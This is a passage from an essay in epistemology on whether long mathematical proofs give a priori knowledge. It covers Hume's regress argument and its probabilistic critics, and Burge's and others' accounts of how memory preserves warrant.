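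Hume supports this claim by describing how mathematicians behave. No algebraist fully trusts a new result. His confidence grows each time he runs over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. The proof stays the same throughout, but he gains more of the kind of evidence that experience has taught him to trust. De Pierris (2005) explains in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning* that whether somebody applied a rule correctly on a given occasion is a matter of fact, which people settle by experience. She traces the argument to Descartes' picture of a long deduction as a series of separate acts of thought. Since these acts happen at different times, something can disturb the reasoner between them.

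Hume says merchants are just as cautious. They rely on the way they set out their accounts, which gives more security than the accountant's skill alone. Nobody claims that the total of a long column of figures is more than probable, and Hume argues that even the shortest sum is only probable too. If we shorten the column little by little until only two numbers are left, we can't say at what length probability turns into knowledge. Yet he thinks knowledge can't change gradually into probability, because it is either wholly present or wholly absent. He adds that if the single additions were certain, the total would be certain too, unless a whole can differ from all its parts.

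A boundary may exist even if it is hard to find. As for wholes and parts, a long sum is more than a collection of single additions, because the accountant also has to carry each subtotal to the next line. If she adds 7 and 5, gets 12, and then carries 21, the total can be wrong even though every addition is correct. She can therefore doubt the total without doubting that 7 and 5 make 12. At least some of the uncertainty of long sums comes from memory and copying, and that uncertainty gives no reason to doubt the shortest sums.

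### A thousand steps at 0.999

Hume gives no figures, but an example can illustrate his point. Suppose a prover has a 0.999 probability of getting each step right, independently of the other steps. Her probability of getting every step right is about 0.99 for a proof of eight steps, drops below one half at step 693, and is about 0.37 (0.999^1000) for 1,000 steps. To have a 95 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, she would have to average no more than one mistake in about 19,500 steps.

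The figure of 0.37 is the probability of a faultless proof, and the theorem may be true even if the proof has a fault. The prover who misremembered Euclid's lemma still reached a true conclusion. The figure also depends on mistakes being independent. If the prover makes most of her mistakes on days when she is tired, more than 37 percent of her long proofs will be faultless, even with the same average error rate. Researchers have to measure whether a language model's mistakes are independent.

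If she rereads the proof and corrects nine out of ten of her mistakes, the chance that it is faultless rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An equally effective third reading would raise it to 0.99. The algebraist's confidence grows in roughly this way. In practice, the third reading will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, because a person who has overlooked a mistake twice is likely to overlook it again. A friend may notice mistakes that she overlooks, which would explain why the approval of friends adds more confidence than another reading of one's own.

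### Doubting one's own estimate

Suppose the prover looks at her record, finds that 95 of her last 100 proofs were correct, and lowers her confidence in the theorem to 0.95. Hume says that reason obliges her to consider also that she might have misjudged her record. Even if she decides that her estimate was sound, that decision is only probable, so it must weaken her original belief a little more. The same is true of her judgment of that decision, and so on without end. Hume concludes that nothing will be left of her belief, since "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*". Millican calls this the Regress Argument.

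This decline is different from the one from 0.999 to 0.37, which happens over the steps of one proof. That decline is greater for longer proofs and ends with the last step. In the Regress Argument, the proof stays the same length while the prover makes more and more judgments about herself. If the argument works, it destroys her belief that two and two make four as completely as her belief in a theorem with a thousand-step proof.

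Hume's "nothing" corresponds to a probability of 0.5, not 0. He speaks of a "total extinction of belief", whereas a probability of 0 would mean that the prover ended up sure her theorem was wrong. Millican points out that elsewhere Hume measures the force of evidence by subtracting unfavourable cases from favourable ones, and gives the formula (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*) for *p* favourable and *n* unfavourable cases. A record of 95 successes and 5 failures scores 0.9. A record of 50 of each scores 0, because the evidence favours neither side.

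### Why belief survives

Hume did not expect anyone, including himself, to give up all their beliefs. He says nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After the first and second assessments, the mind's activity becomes "forc'd and unnatural" and its ideas grow faint, so later assessments have little effect, even though they rest on the same principles as the earlier ones. He compares this with metaphysics, where an argument that would convince us in history or politics barely moves us, because the effort of following it disturbs the feelings on which belief depends. He concludes that belief belongs more to feeling than to thought, because if belief were only a matter of thought, the Regress Argument would have destroyed it.

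On Hume's account, subtle reasoning convinces us less the more effort it takes to follow. A reader exhausted by a thousand-step proof would therefore be less convinced than a reader of an eight-step proof, even if she had good reason to think she had made no mistake. Her weaker conviction would then reflect her psychology rather than how likely she was to have erred.

To answer the sceptic properly, a critic has to find a faulty step in his argument. Some critics instead dismissed him quickly, saying that if his arguments are strong, reason has some authority after all, and if they are weak, they cannot harm it. Hume thought this unfair because the sceptic starts by relying on reason's authority, and as his argument weakens reason, it weakens itself equally, until neither has any force.

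### Reid's reply

Thomas Reid (2006), in *Reasoning*, an essay first published in 1785, thought he could find several flaws in Hume's argument. He grants that human beings are fallible and should judge modestly, but denies that this turns demonstration into probability. A supposed demonstration with one false step is not a proof at all, so it cannot be a merely probable one. Reid is right about proofs, but Hume can answer that a prover still has to decide whether what she has is a proof, and she may be wrong.

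Reid is more effective against the Regress Argument. He imagines that he has repeatedly checked one of Euclid's theorems and that everyone else who has checked it agrees with him. A sceptic doesn't object to any particular step but reminds him that he is fallible. Reid replies that he has already allowed for this, and that subtracting it again would count it twice. He then considers how likely he is to have gone wrong. The proof is short and clear, he has nothing to gain from the result, and he has had plenty of practice. If he judges that a mistake is very unlikely, this should support the theorem, just as evidence of a witness's good character supports their testimony. If he judges that a mistake is likely, he should check the proof again, because it may still be correct, just as a corrupt judge may have passed a just sentence.

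A favourable assessment of a prover's reliability can raise or lower her confidence, depending on how confident she was to begin with. Learning that she is right 95 percent of the time should lower her confidence if she was certain of her theorem, but raise it if she had allowed for mistakes and started at 90 percent. Reid accuses Hume of assuming that everyone begins by thinking herself infallible, when any sensible person already allows for her fallibility in her first judgment. Without that assumption, Hume has no reason to say that a favourable assessment must weaken the belief.

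Reid also observes that infinitely many losses can add up to a finite one. If a confidence of 1 falls by 0.1, then by 0.01, then by 0.001 and so on, it never drops below 0.88. So Hume's principle about finite objects is false as he states it. Robert Fogelin, a modern commentator, replied that Hume needs only the further assumption that the chance of error never falls below some fixed amount. That is plausible, since few people would become steadily surer with each further assessment of their own judgment. But the assumption supports Hume's conclusion only if the doubts combine by multiplication.

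### Why the calculation does not give zero

Commentators who have put the Regress Argument into symbols have usually multiplied the reliabilities of the successive assessments. If each assessment is 95 percent reliable, confidence falls to 0.36 after twenty of them and to zero in an endless series. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, argue that this method breaks an elementary rule of probability. In their example, Maurice adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and correctly gets 500,500. He might have overestimated his skill at arithmetic and still have the right total, perhaps because two of his mistakes cancelled out. His confidence in the total has to include this possibility as well as the possibility that he judged his skill correctly.

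Suppose a claim has probability 0.95 if the check on it is sound and 0.2 if it is not. If *q* is the probability that the check is sound, the claim's probability is 0.95*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.75*q*. Now suppose that each check depends in the same way on a further check of its own. With one check, which we assume to be sound, the claim has probability 0.95. With two, the nearer check has probability 0.95, so the claim has 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.913. Writing *p*ₙ for the claim's probability with *n* checks gives the rule

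*p*ₙ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.75*p*ₙ.

The value stops changing when *p* = 0.2 + 0.75*p*, that is, at 0.8. The table compares this with multiplication.

| Number of checks | Both cases included, last check assumed sound | Both cases included, last check assumed unsound | Multiplication only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.913 | 0.350 | 0.903 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 0.610 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.755 | 0.599 |
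| 20 | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.358 |
| No end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Adding a second check lowers the claim's probability by 0.0375, adding a third lowers it by 0.028, and each later drop is three quarters of the one before. After twenty checks, it hardly matters whether the last was sound. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the effect of each further doubt vanishes, while the belief itself can stay strong. They suspect that Hume confused the two because he lacked the mathematics to separate them.

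Multiplying the probabilities was correct for the thousand steps because a proof with even one mistaken step cannot be faultless, so there is no second case to add. People who multiply in the Regress Argument are treating checks as though they were steps. Millican suspects Hume did something similar. Hume may have been thinking of a bet that pays only if several horses all win, or of a message passed down a line of people.

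The comparison with a message also suggests that the probability calculus does not by itself refute Hume. If 0.2 is changed to 0.05, an unsound check counts against the claim as strongly as a sound one counts for it. The rule becomes *p*ₙ₊₁ = 0.05 + 0.9*p*ₙ, and the value settles at 0.5, which is zero belief on the scale that Millican attributes to Hume. But these figures are odd for a proof. If the prover learns that she misjudged her record, she has less reason to trust the theorem, but she hasn't learned that it is 95 percent likely to be false. If an unsound check instead leaves the theorem's probability at 0.5, endless checking lowers *p*ₙ only to about 0.91.

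### Whether anyone is obliged to continue

All these calculations depend on the assumption that the prover should keep assessing her assessments. Millican denies that she should. He imagines having to solve a quadratic equation when a wrong answer will cost him $1,000. To guard against a mistake, he should check the algebra, perhaps by substituting the solution back in. If someone offers him insurance against the loss, he also has a reason to look at his record. If it shows that he is right 95 percent of the time, he can reasonably pay up to $50.

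Hume now wants Millican to assess his skill at estimating his own reliability. If Millican is worried about the figure of 95 percent, he can count his past results again. A further assessment would help only if he had a record of such estimates and an independent way to check them. If he found that they were always three points too high, he would lower 95 to 92 and pay more for the insurance, but he would keep the same solution to the equation. Almost nobody has a record of assessments more remote than this, so continuing would teach him nothing. It might even do harm. Millican mentions a chess player who broods about his past endgames and plays the present one worse.

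Hume still has defenders. Ted Morris argued in 1989 that if our fallibility is a reason to assess our first judgment, it is also a reason to assess that assessment, and that to stop there is "sheer dogmatism". Henry Allison likewise found no principled place at which a perfectly responsible reasoner could stop. This is the best case for the regress, because it needs no assumption about multiplying probabilities. But a prover who has no further evidence to consult can stop without claiming that her last assessment was infallible, because another assessment would be based on no evidence and would give her no reason to change her mind. Millican adds that Hume himself tells us to judge reason by its record, and endless self-assessment has a poor record.

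Other defenders think that the calculations misrepresent Hume. According to *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, he thinks of reasoning as a chain of ideas in the mind, so treating probabilities as values attached to propositions distorts his argument. Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, reads each check as a confirmation that serves as evidence for the judgment below it. Doubt about any confirmation then weakens everything that depends on it, whatever the exact figures, though Ressler leaves open whether belief would fall to zero. On this reading, too, the prover can answer that her main evidence for the theorem is the proof. If she loses a confirmation, she loses the support it added but still has the proof.

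Ressler and Morris also hold that Hume wanted to refute people who think that reason alone produces belief, by showing that such people would have no beliefs left, and that he was not defending scepticism himself. Hume does draw a similar conclusion about belief, and he calls the sceptics "that fantastic sect". Millican replies that the refutation works only if reason really requires the regress, because otherwise Hume's opponents have nothing to answer.

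In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume left out the Regress Argument. He now advised readers to start from clear principles, advance cautiously and "review frequently our conclusions", which means going over the reasoning itself, much as Descartes recommended. Millican conjectures, though Hume never said so, that Hume tried to illustrate the Regress Argument with examples, as he did with arguments throughout the *Enquiry*, and couldn't.

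The Uncertainty Argument does not depend on the regress. Someone who has finished a thousand-step proof should not be certain that it is free of errors, and she can learn roughly how much to doubt it only from experience. But her warrant for the theorem need not come from experience. If she learned that she had a fever while she worked, she would also have an empirical reason for doubt, yet a prover who was well does not use her good health as a premise.

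## Burge: memory preserves the warrant of earlier steps

A prover who knows how often people make mistakes has an empirical reason to doubt a long proof. Roderick Chisholm went further and thought that a long proof itself contains empirical premises, because the prover has to rely on her memory to complete it.

### Chisholm on long deductions

*Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* quotes Chisholm's claim in *Theory of Knowledge* (1977) that if we must rely on memory at various stages of a demonstration, we are "using as premises contingent propositions about what we happen to remember". A contingent proposition is one that might have been false, for example that someone proved a certain lemma last Tuesday. Chisholm allows that we may have "demonstrative knowledge" of the conclusion in a broad sense, but he denies that we have an a priori demonstration of it.

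Chisholm also held that when we know something, we can know what our grounds for it are. The article argues for his conclusion from a view of this kind, which it calls internalism. On this view, a person who believes something that is not self-evident must be able to call to mind an argument for it and offer that argument in defence of her belief. She must also be able to defend the argument's premises in the same way, until she reaches premises that need no defence. Her belief is justified a priori only if she can see, without relying on sense experience, that those last premises are true.

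Suppose a prover starts from two such premises, A₁ and A₂, and reaches a theorem after a thousand short inferences. If someone asks her to defend the theorem, she has three options:

- She can try to repeat the thousand inferences, but she cannot call them all to mind.
- She can say that A₁ and A₂ are true and that the theorem follows from them. But it is not self-evident that the theorem follows, and she would need the thousand inferences to prove it.
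- She can say that she seems to remember deducing the theorem by valid steps, and that she would not seem to remember this unless it were true. She can easily keep this argument in mind, but its premises are about her and her memory, so it is not a priori.

So an internalist has to agree with Chisholm that, even after a short proof, the prover loses her a priori justification once she can no longer recall the steps.

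The article nevertheless calls this a "pyrrhic victory" for Chisholm. Suppose, as Descartes did, that the only beliefs that need no defence are simple mathematical and conceptual truths and some beliefs about one's own present thoughts and experiences. The reliability of memory is not among them, and there seems to be no a priori proof of it. The prover's third argument then fails too, and she has no justification of any kind for her theorem. The same is true of every theorem with a long proof, so a critic can reasonably suspect that the internalist's standard is at fault.

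### Memory without premises about memory

Burge begins *Content Preservation* by setting aside Descartes' claim that long deductions give certainty. He keeps the claim that they give demonstrative knowledge, and adds that this knowledge is a priori. He agrees with Chisholm that the prover relies on memory, but denies that she therefore uses premises about memory. In the passages that *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* quotes, he says that memory supplies the earlier steps of a demonstration without adding claims about memory, the reasoner or past events.

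The prover at line 6 of Euclid's proof could use her memory of the lemma in either of two ways. She could simply use the lemma:

1. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
2. *N* + 1 is a whole number greater than 1.
3. So some prime divides *N* + 1.

Or she could argue from the fact that she remembers it:

1. I seem to remember proving that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
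2. What I seem to remember proving is usually true.
3. So it is probably true that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.
4. *N* + 1 is a whole number greater than 1.
5. So some prime probably divides *N* + 1.

In the longer argument, her memory is evidence, much as a colleague's report would be, and the conclusion is only probable. Locke's argument from unchanging relations also starts from a premise about memory. In the shorter argument, she remembers the lemma, but none of the premises are about her memory. Burge calls this use of memory purely preservative and contrasts it with substantive uses, in which the thinker needs premises about her memory.

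Memory must preserve both the words of a step and whether the thinker has accepted it as true. Burge describes this as keeping steps "together with their judgmental force". At line 7 of Euclid's proof, for example, the prover supposes that *q* is on the list of primes to show that it is not. If she later remembered "*q* is on the list" as something she had established, she would contradict herself at line 8.

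In later work, Burge distinguished three kinds of memory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Experiential memory is remembering something one experienced, from one's own point of view, such as blowing out the candles at one's fourteenth birthday party. Substantive content memory is recalling a fact one did not experience, for example that the United States tried at least a dozen times to assassinate Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory keeps a content available for later use, along with its warrant and the thinker's attitude towards it.

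A prover may have experiential memory of proving a lemma as well as purely preservative memory of the lemma. Suppose she pictures herself proving it in a library, then learns that she proved it on a train. On Burge's view, she could keep her warrant for the lemma, because the picture was never her reason for believing it. She would lose that warrant only if her mistake about the place gave her a serious reason to doubt that she had proved the lemma at all.

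### Being entitled to rely on memory

Burge divides warrant into justification and entitlement to explain how the prover can be right to rely on memory without an argument that memory is reliable. A justification consists of reasons the thinker has. An entitlement is a right to rely on something, and the thinker can have this right without understanding, or even having access to, what gives it to her.

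Perception is his clearest example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a child is entitled to believe what she sees if three conditions hold. Her belief must come from a natural perceptual ability that is working properly. Beliefs of that type must be reliable in a suitable environment, and the belief must draw its content from perceptual states that are usually accurate. She does not need to know any of this or even have the concept of reliability. A philosopher can work out what her entitlement consists in, but she has it even if no one does.

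Burge says we are entitled in the same way to rely on memory, other things being equal. A thinker can have both an entitlement and a justification for the same belief. At line 4, the prover has a justification for the lemma, because she understands why lines 1 to 4 support it. At line 6, she is entitled to rely on her memory to make the lemma available again. On Burge's view, a thinker must possess her evidence. The prover may never have thought about how reliable her memory is, so its reliability is not evidence she uses.

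It is less clear what memory has preserved once she has forgotten lines 1 to 4. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, presents the difficulty as a conflict among four assumptions:

- Somebody who knows something must believe it for conclusive reasons.
- Somebody who knows a thing by memory depends on reasons she had earlier.
- She must still possess those reasons now.
- Memory cannot preserve reasons.

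If all four were true, nobody could know anything by memory. One can avoid this conclusion by denying the fourth and saying that a person who remembers something keeps her reasons for it, but then it is hard to explain in what sense the prover still has reasons she cannot recall. Longworth mentions that one can also read Burge as appealing to warrants instead of reasons. On that reading, the prover may have lost her reasons for the lemma but kept the warrant they gave her.

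### The argument from reinvocation

Burge's main argument is that Chisholm's requirement would apply to every inference. If reasoning needed premises about memory wherever memory could fail, he says, no reasoning at all would be free of such premises, because "any reasoning in time must use memory". In later work he adds that inference presupposes that a thinker can use a step again with its warrant unchanged. Together these claims give the following argument:

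1. Every inference takes time. When a thinker draws a conclusion, she relies on premises that she accepted at least a moment earlier.
2. To draw the conclusion, she must be able to reinvoke those premises with the same warrant they had when she accepted them.
3. Suppose she could reinvoke a premise only with the help of another, such as "I accepted this for good reasons, and my memory is reliable".
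4. She would have to retain this further premise until she used it. By the same rule she would then need yet another premise about memory, and so on without end.
5. She could therefore never complete an inference, not even one with two premises.
6. But people do complete inferences. So a thinker can reinvoke a premise without using a premise about memory.

Chisholm could challenge step 1 by saying that in a short inference the premises never leave the thinker's mind, so she attends to them and does not need to remember them. Descartes defended his proof of God's existence in the same way. Both replies face the difficulty that even a single act of attention takes time. Chisholm would have to explain why retaining a premise for five seconds needs no premise about memory when retaining it for an hour does.

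He could also challenge step 4. The belief "I seem to remember proving the lemma" describes the prover's present state, so she can form it when she needs it. But her belief that "my memory is reliable" rests on how often her memory has been right, and she has to remember those occasions. So the regress arises for at least one of the premises Chisholm's prover needs.

The argument therefore makes a good case that people can rely on memory without premises about it. But this alone doesn't make a proof's conclusion a priori. On Burge's own account, the child who sees a ball uses no premise about her eyesight, yet her belief that there is a ball is empirical. Christensen and Kornblith similarly ask why relying on a premise should differ deeply from relying on a process whose reliability that premise asserts.

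So Burge's conclusion depends mostly on step 2, especially the claim that the warrant stays the same. If a lemma reused at line 6 has exactly the warrant it had at line 4, and that warrant was a priori, then the warrant is still a priori at line 6. Burge supports step 2 by arguing that if the thinker could not simply rely on her earlier steps, she would have to acquire their warrant again at each use, and reasoning over time would be impossible.

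That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A critic could say that reinvocation perhaps weakens the warrant a little or adds an empirical element to it, but doesn't destroy it. Reasoning would still be possible, although long proofs would not be purely a priori.

Burge's best reply is that memory, unlike perception, adds no new information. The child learns something new about the ball by seeing it, but the prover learns nothing new about numbers by remembering the lemma, and everything that supports the lemma was already there at line 4. If memory adds no support of its own, it cannot add empirical support. Christensen and Kornblith object that human memory does not work this way, and whether they are right is partly a question for psychology.

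### Euclid's lemma after a thousand lines

Suppose again that a thousand lines separate the lemma from line 6. On Chisholm's view, the prover now needs a line that Euclid never wrote, "I remember proving the lemma". That line is about this prover, so another prover working from the same book needs one about herself. The two would then have different proofs that there are infinitely many primes. On Burge's view, they have the same proof, and all its premises are about numbers.

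If the prover's memory has worked properly, the lemma still has, at line 6, whatever warrant lines 1 to 4 gave it. The lemma and the fact that *N* + 1 is greater than 1 together warrant line 6. This holds even if she has forgotten why a decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers must end and cannot explain it to a critic. But memory cannot supply warrant that was missing at the start, so the pupil who accepted the lemma because he liked the sound of it still has no warrant for it a thousand lines later.

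If the prover misremembers the lemma as "every whole number has a prime divisor", the warrant of lines 1 to 4 does not carry over, because she did not prove that claim. She cannot notice the difference by reflecting, which an internalist will find hard to accept. Burge can accept this because he does not require a thinker to have access to the conditions on which her entitlement depends.

Her memory must therefore work properly for her to keep her warrant. Yet according to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge also claims that the justificatory force of a preserved belief does not depend on the reliability of the process that preserves it. The two claims are compatible if properly functioning memory is a condition for keeping the warrant but not part of what supports the belief. Similarly, an accountant must carry a subtotal correctly to get the right final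 total, but carrying it correctly is no reason to think the subtotal was right.

### When the prover has reason to doubt

The prover can also lose her warrant when her memory has worked perfectly, because she may acquire a defeater, such as the news that she had a high fever when she proved the lemma. She can then go through lines 1 to 4 again, which gives her a new warrant that does not depend on her reasoning during the fever, or she can look for evidence that her mind was clear that day. Burge counts a use of memory as substantive when there is special reason to doubt the memory, so if she relies on that evidence, her warrant for the lemma is partly empirical.

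The length of a proof may provide a defeater. A prover who knows that she probably makes a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps has a reason to doubt her long proofs that does not apply to her short ones. This doubt rests on her own record, unlike the general sceptical worry about memory, which McGrath sets aside. Burge can therefore agree with Hume that she should be less confident in a longer proof, while denying that the proof contains a premise about her.

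But this reply partly supports Chisholm. Suppose the prover rereads the proof to answer the doubt. How far this should restore her confidence depends on what share of her mistakes she catches, which she can learn only from experience. If she needs to know this before she can rely on the theorem again, her warrant for it seems to rest partly on experience. Burge's claim is therefore easier to defend for a careful prover whose proof is short enough that she has no evidence of a probable mistake.

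### From one proof to retained belief in general

So far Burge's claim concerns a person who is still working through a proof. McGrath points out that it does not by itself apply to beliefs that people simply keep. Someone who proved Pythagoras' theorem at school and thinks of it again twenty years later is not continuing an argument, so none of her inferences fails if she now has no warrant for the theorem. The argument from reinvocation is about what inference requires, so it gives no reason to say that she still has her warrant.

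Burge nevertheless came to accept the wider claim that retained beliefs in general keep their warrant. Burge (1997), *Interlocution, perception, and memory*, replies to Christensen and Kornblith and develops his earlier account. McGrath cites this reply as endorsing the wider claim and explains why Burge would find it natural. Burge holds that a prover keeps her warrant because she has retained the belief, not because she has kept the mental states that first gave it to her. If her warrant depended on those states, she would need new reasons as soon as she forgot the old ones, which is the result Burge most wants to avoid. People also retain beliefs outside proofs, so the same account applies there.

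There is a further reason to think that the end of an argument makes no difference to warrant. A mathematician may prove a lemma in spring and use it in autumn, after months of other work. Suppose she keeps her warrant over the summer because she will return to the proof. It would then be odd if she lost it when she decided to abandon the project, since her memory of the lemma and its origin are the same in both cases.

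Christensen and Kornblith show what the wider claim commits Burge to by imagining Annie, who believes Pythagoras' theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof, accepted her teacher's word without question, or believed a fellow student after deciding that he was not lying. If her belief is not warranted a priori even when she originally proved the theorem, it is hard to see why relying on memory within a proof should be harmless, since she relies on it in the same way in both cases. If purely preservative memory is enough to make her warrant a priori, then her belief that George Washington was President of the United States is also warranted a priori, because she retains it in the same way.

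The remaining option, which fits Burge's view, is that whether her belief is warranted a priori depends on how she acquired it. Two people could then have the same beliefs, reasons, abilities and memories today, while only one of them is warranted a priori in believing the theorem, because she proved it twenty years ago and the other took someone's word for it. Christensen and Kornblith do not think this refutes the proposal, but they expect many philosophers to find it unattractive.

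On Burge's account, two provers can be exactly alike at line 900 and still differ in warrant. Suppose one proved the lemma at line 4, while the other guessed it and has forgotten that she guessed. Only the first has warrant for what follows from the lemma. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to object to a similar difference twenty years after a proof. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) argues similarly that a person's evidence does not depend only on how she is now. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the World Series in 2005, for example, but remembers neither the event nor learning of it. He holds that a retained fact can sometimes be a starting point for reasoning, without being inferred from how things seem now.

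McGrath calls the general view preservationism, and his formulation also includes a negative claim. Unless special reasons intervene, a belief that a person formed irrationally remains irrational for as long as she keeps it, even after she has forgotten how she formed it. The argument from reinvocation does not support this claim. It may show that memory can carry warrant forward, but it leaves open whether a person can gain a right to a belief simply by holding it for a long time and finding no reason to give it up.

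## Rival accounts of what memory contributes to justification

Critics of preservationism often attack only one part of it. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise 2016) separates McGrath's two claims, that justified beliefs stay justified and that unjustified ones stay unjustified, from a third claim that is sometimes also called preservationism. The third claim is that memory never produces justification of its own, so all of a remembered belief's justification comes from some other source, such as perception or proof.

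Most people in this debate use "justification" broadly, roughly as Burge uses "warrant". Frise observes that for over forty years hardly anyone challenged the claim that justified beliefs stay justified, and that well-known opponents of preservationism accept it. That claim is enough to justify a prover in reusing a sound lemma. To show that her justification is still a priori, she must also show that memory adds nothing empirical to it, which Christensen and Kornblith deny.

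### Memory that rebuilds what it keeps

In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith argue against a view they call the Hall of Records, on which people store a belief and later retrieve it unchanged. Psychologists generally abandoned this view during the twentieth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*. A person's interests and other beliefs affect what she takes in, stores and retrieves. She often remembers something only because it fits with her other beliefs, many of which come from experience.

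Christensen and Kornblith argue that the beliefs that sustain a memory contribute to its justification. They imagine two people, Sophie and Sam, who both learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus and have since forgotten those reasons. Both would have forgotten the fact too if it did not fit with so much else they believe about the Vikings. Sophie learned those other beliefs in an excellent course. Sam got his from a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb and discovered the polio vaccine but takes no position on Columbus. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief about Columbus is justified and Sam's is not, and they attribute the difference to the beliefs that sustain the memory. If those beliefs are empirical, the justification is empirical too.

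One could object that Sam's memory does justify his belief, but that his foolish beliefs about the Vikings defeat this justification. The reply is that nothing in the book counts against the claim about Columbus, and that Sam's weakness for charismatic crackpots is no evidence that he has a bad memory. He has no defeater, so his memory must have given him less justification to begin with.

In his 1997 reply, Burge still held that retained beliefs keep their warrant. A defender of this view must distinguish what supports a belief from what keeps it available. Suppose a prover remembers Euclid's lemma only because she connects it with a silly story about Euclid's life, which she believes without evidence. Her belief in the story hardly makes her belief in the lemma unjustified. Christensen and Kornblith can reply that the story has no bearing on whether the lemma is true, whereas Sam's other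 beliefs make his claim about the Vikings seem more plausible to him. If so, their conclusion covers only cases where other beliefs make the remembered one seem more plausible.

The preservationist has a better answer for mathematics. A prover may remember the lemma because it fits with other things she knows about divisibility. If she proved those as well, then by Christensen and Kornblith's own principle her justification for the lemma is still a priori. Christensen and Kornblith admit that they have not shown that every remembered mathematical belief depends on an empirical one. They say that how much purely a priori reasoning people manage is an empirical question, and a hard one, because people have little access to how their own memories work. Their argument therefore shows only that a long proof may come to rest partly on experience.

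### Anaphora and traces

Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, sides with Burge but thinks that his defenders must specify how memory preserves content. Lawlor's candidate mechanism is anaphoric thinking. A pronoun is anaphoric when it gets its reference from an earlier expression. In "Euclid proved a lemma and used it later", "it" refers to the lemma already mentioned, and the reader does not have to work out again which lemma that is. Lawlor proposes that a later thought can depend on an earlier one in a similar way, without any pronouns in a mental language, and that anaphoric thinking is a basic feature of how the mind is organised.

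If Lawlor is right, the prover at line 6 can think of the lemma she proved at line 4 without reconstructing it from clues. But she also needs to know its content to derive line 6. A prover who has forgotten the restriction to numbers greater than 1 may still refer to the right lemma as "the lemma I proved" while being wrong about its content. Anaphora would explain how memory preserves content when it works, but psychologists would have to find out how often people remember this way.

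Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, agrees with Burge that people need no premises about memory, but denies that memory preserves beliefs. In one example, he is away from Vancouver and believes that Rob Feenie is the executive chef of the restaurant Lumière. When a friend tells him that the restaurant now lists someone else, he comes to believe that Feenie used to be the chef. He has forgotten nothing, so something has survived the change, but it cannot be the belief that Feenie is the chef, which he has given up. Matthen calls what survives a trace, and holds that people construct a belief from it using further information, such as whether anything has changed since. He concludes that the original warrant does not survive intact.

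Matthen doubts that mathematical truths are an exception, even though they do not change. He thinks that when he remembers that 7 + 5 = 12, he still has to update, taking into account that arithmetical sentences always express the same proposition. This consideration resembles Locke's premise that the relations between unchanging ideas do not change. A preservationist can accept such a premise in a proof, because it is not about the prover or her past and does not seem to need support from experience. She can also deny that it is a premise, since reasoners follow many rules that they never state as premises. Matthen allows that his account may be only a small correction to Burge's.

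Matthen also makes an exception for the "specious present", the short stretch of time that people experience as a whole. When he says "My name is Mohan Matthen", he is still aware of the first sound as he makes the last, and he thinks grasping a proof might work the same way. That would help Descartes with a proof short enough for one act of attention. In a proof of a thousand steps, the prover would still have to rebuild most of the earlier steps from traces.

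### Seeming to remember as evidence

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has now. Remembered beliefs are a problem for this view because people forget much of their evidence. McGrath is very confident that there were three Punic Wars, the wars between Rome and Carthage, but the other facts he can recall about them hardly show that there were exactly three. He has better evidence that it will rain this week, since he has just looked at the forecast, but he would be wrong to be as sure of the rain as of the number of wars.

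Evidentialists usually answer that seeming to remember something is itself evidence for it. A child who seems to see a red ball has some justification for believing that there is one. Likewise, if she seems to remember that there were three wars, she has some justification for believing that there were, and she doesn't need any beliefs about her memory to have it. A prover who seems to remember the lemma is therefore justified in using it, without the premise that Chisholm thought she needed.

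Frise has an example that favours this answer. Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has since forgotten his evidence. At noon today a mental twin of Smith comes into existence, with the same beliefs, experiences and dispositions, although all the twin's apparent memories are misleading. Since the two have the same mental states, it is odd to say that only Smith is justified. A preservationist explains Smith's justification by his past, but the twin has no past. She must therefore either deny that the twin is justified or explain his justification in another way, whereas an evidentialist can explain both cases in the same way.

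The preservationist can answer that seeming to remember is too rare to justify most of what people believe. At line 5 the prover already believes the lemma, though nothing has yet brought it to mind. McGrath points out that people often have no special experience of remembering a fact even when they use it in conscious reasoning. The comparison with perception is also weak, because a ball seems to be in front of the person who sees it, but no solutions appear before McGrath when he seems to remember that an equation has two solutions.

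Some evidentialists therefore appeal to dispositions. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend the view that a person can be justified in a belief she is not thinking about if she is disposed to recall its content as something she knows. McGrath, following Alvin Goldman, objects that a person can have such a disposition after forgetting the fact. She may be unable to recall her childhood telephone number, for example, but would recognise it if someone read it out. Until someone does, she has no justification for believing that it was her number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* treats the dispute as unresolved and adds that it is often unclear whether a person has the disposition.

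Longworth gives the preservationist a further argument, about knowledge. People often seem to know things by memory even though they know too little about their earlier selves to show independently that those selves were trustworthy. If this is knowledge, its support seems to come from the reasons they once had rather than from a present feeling of remembering.

### The belief about Hannibal

McGrath's own view is epistemic conservatism. If a person believes something, it is prima facie rational for her to go on believing it, that is, rational unless she has special reasons to stop. The view requires neither present evidence nor a good origin for the belief.

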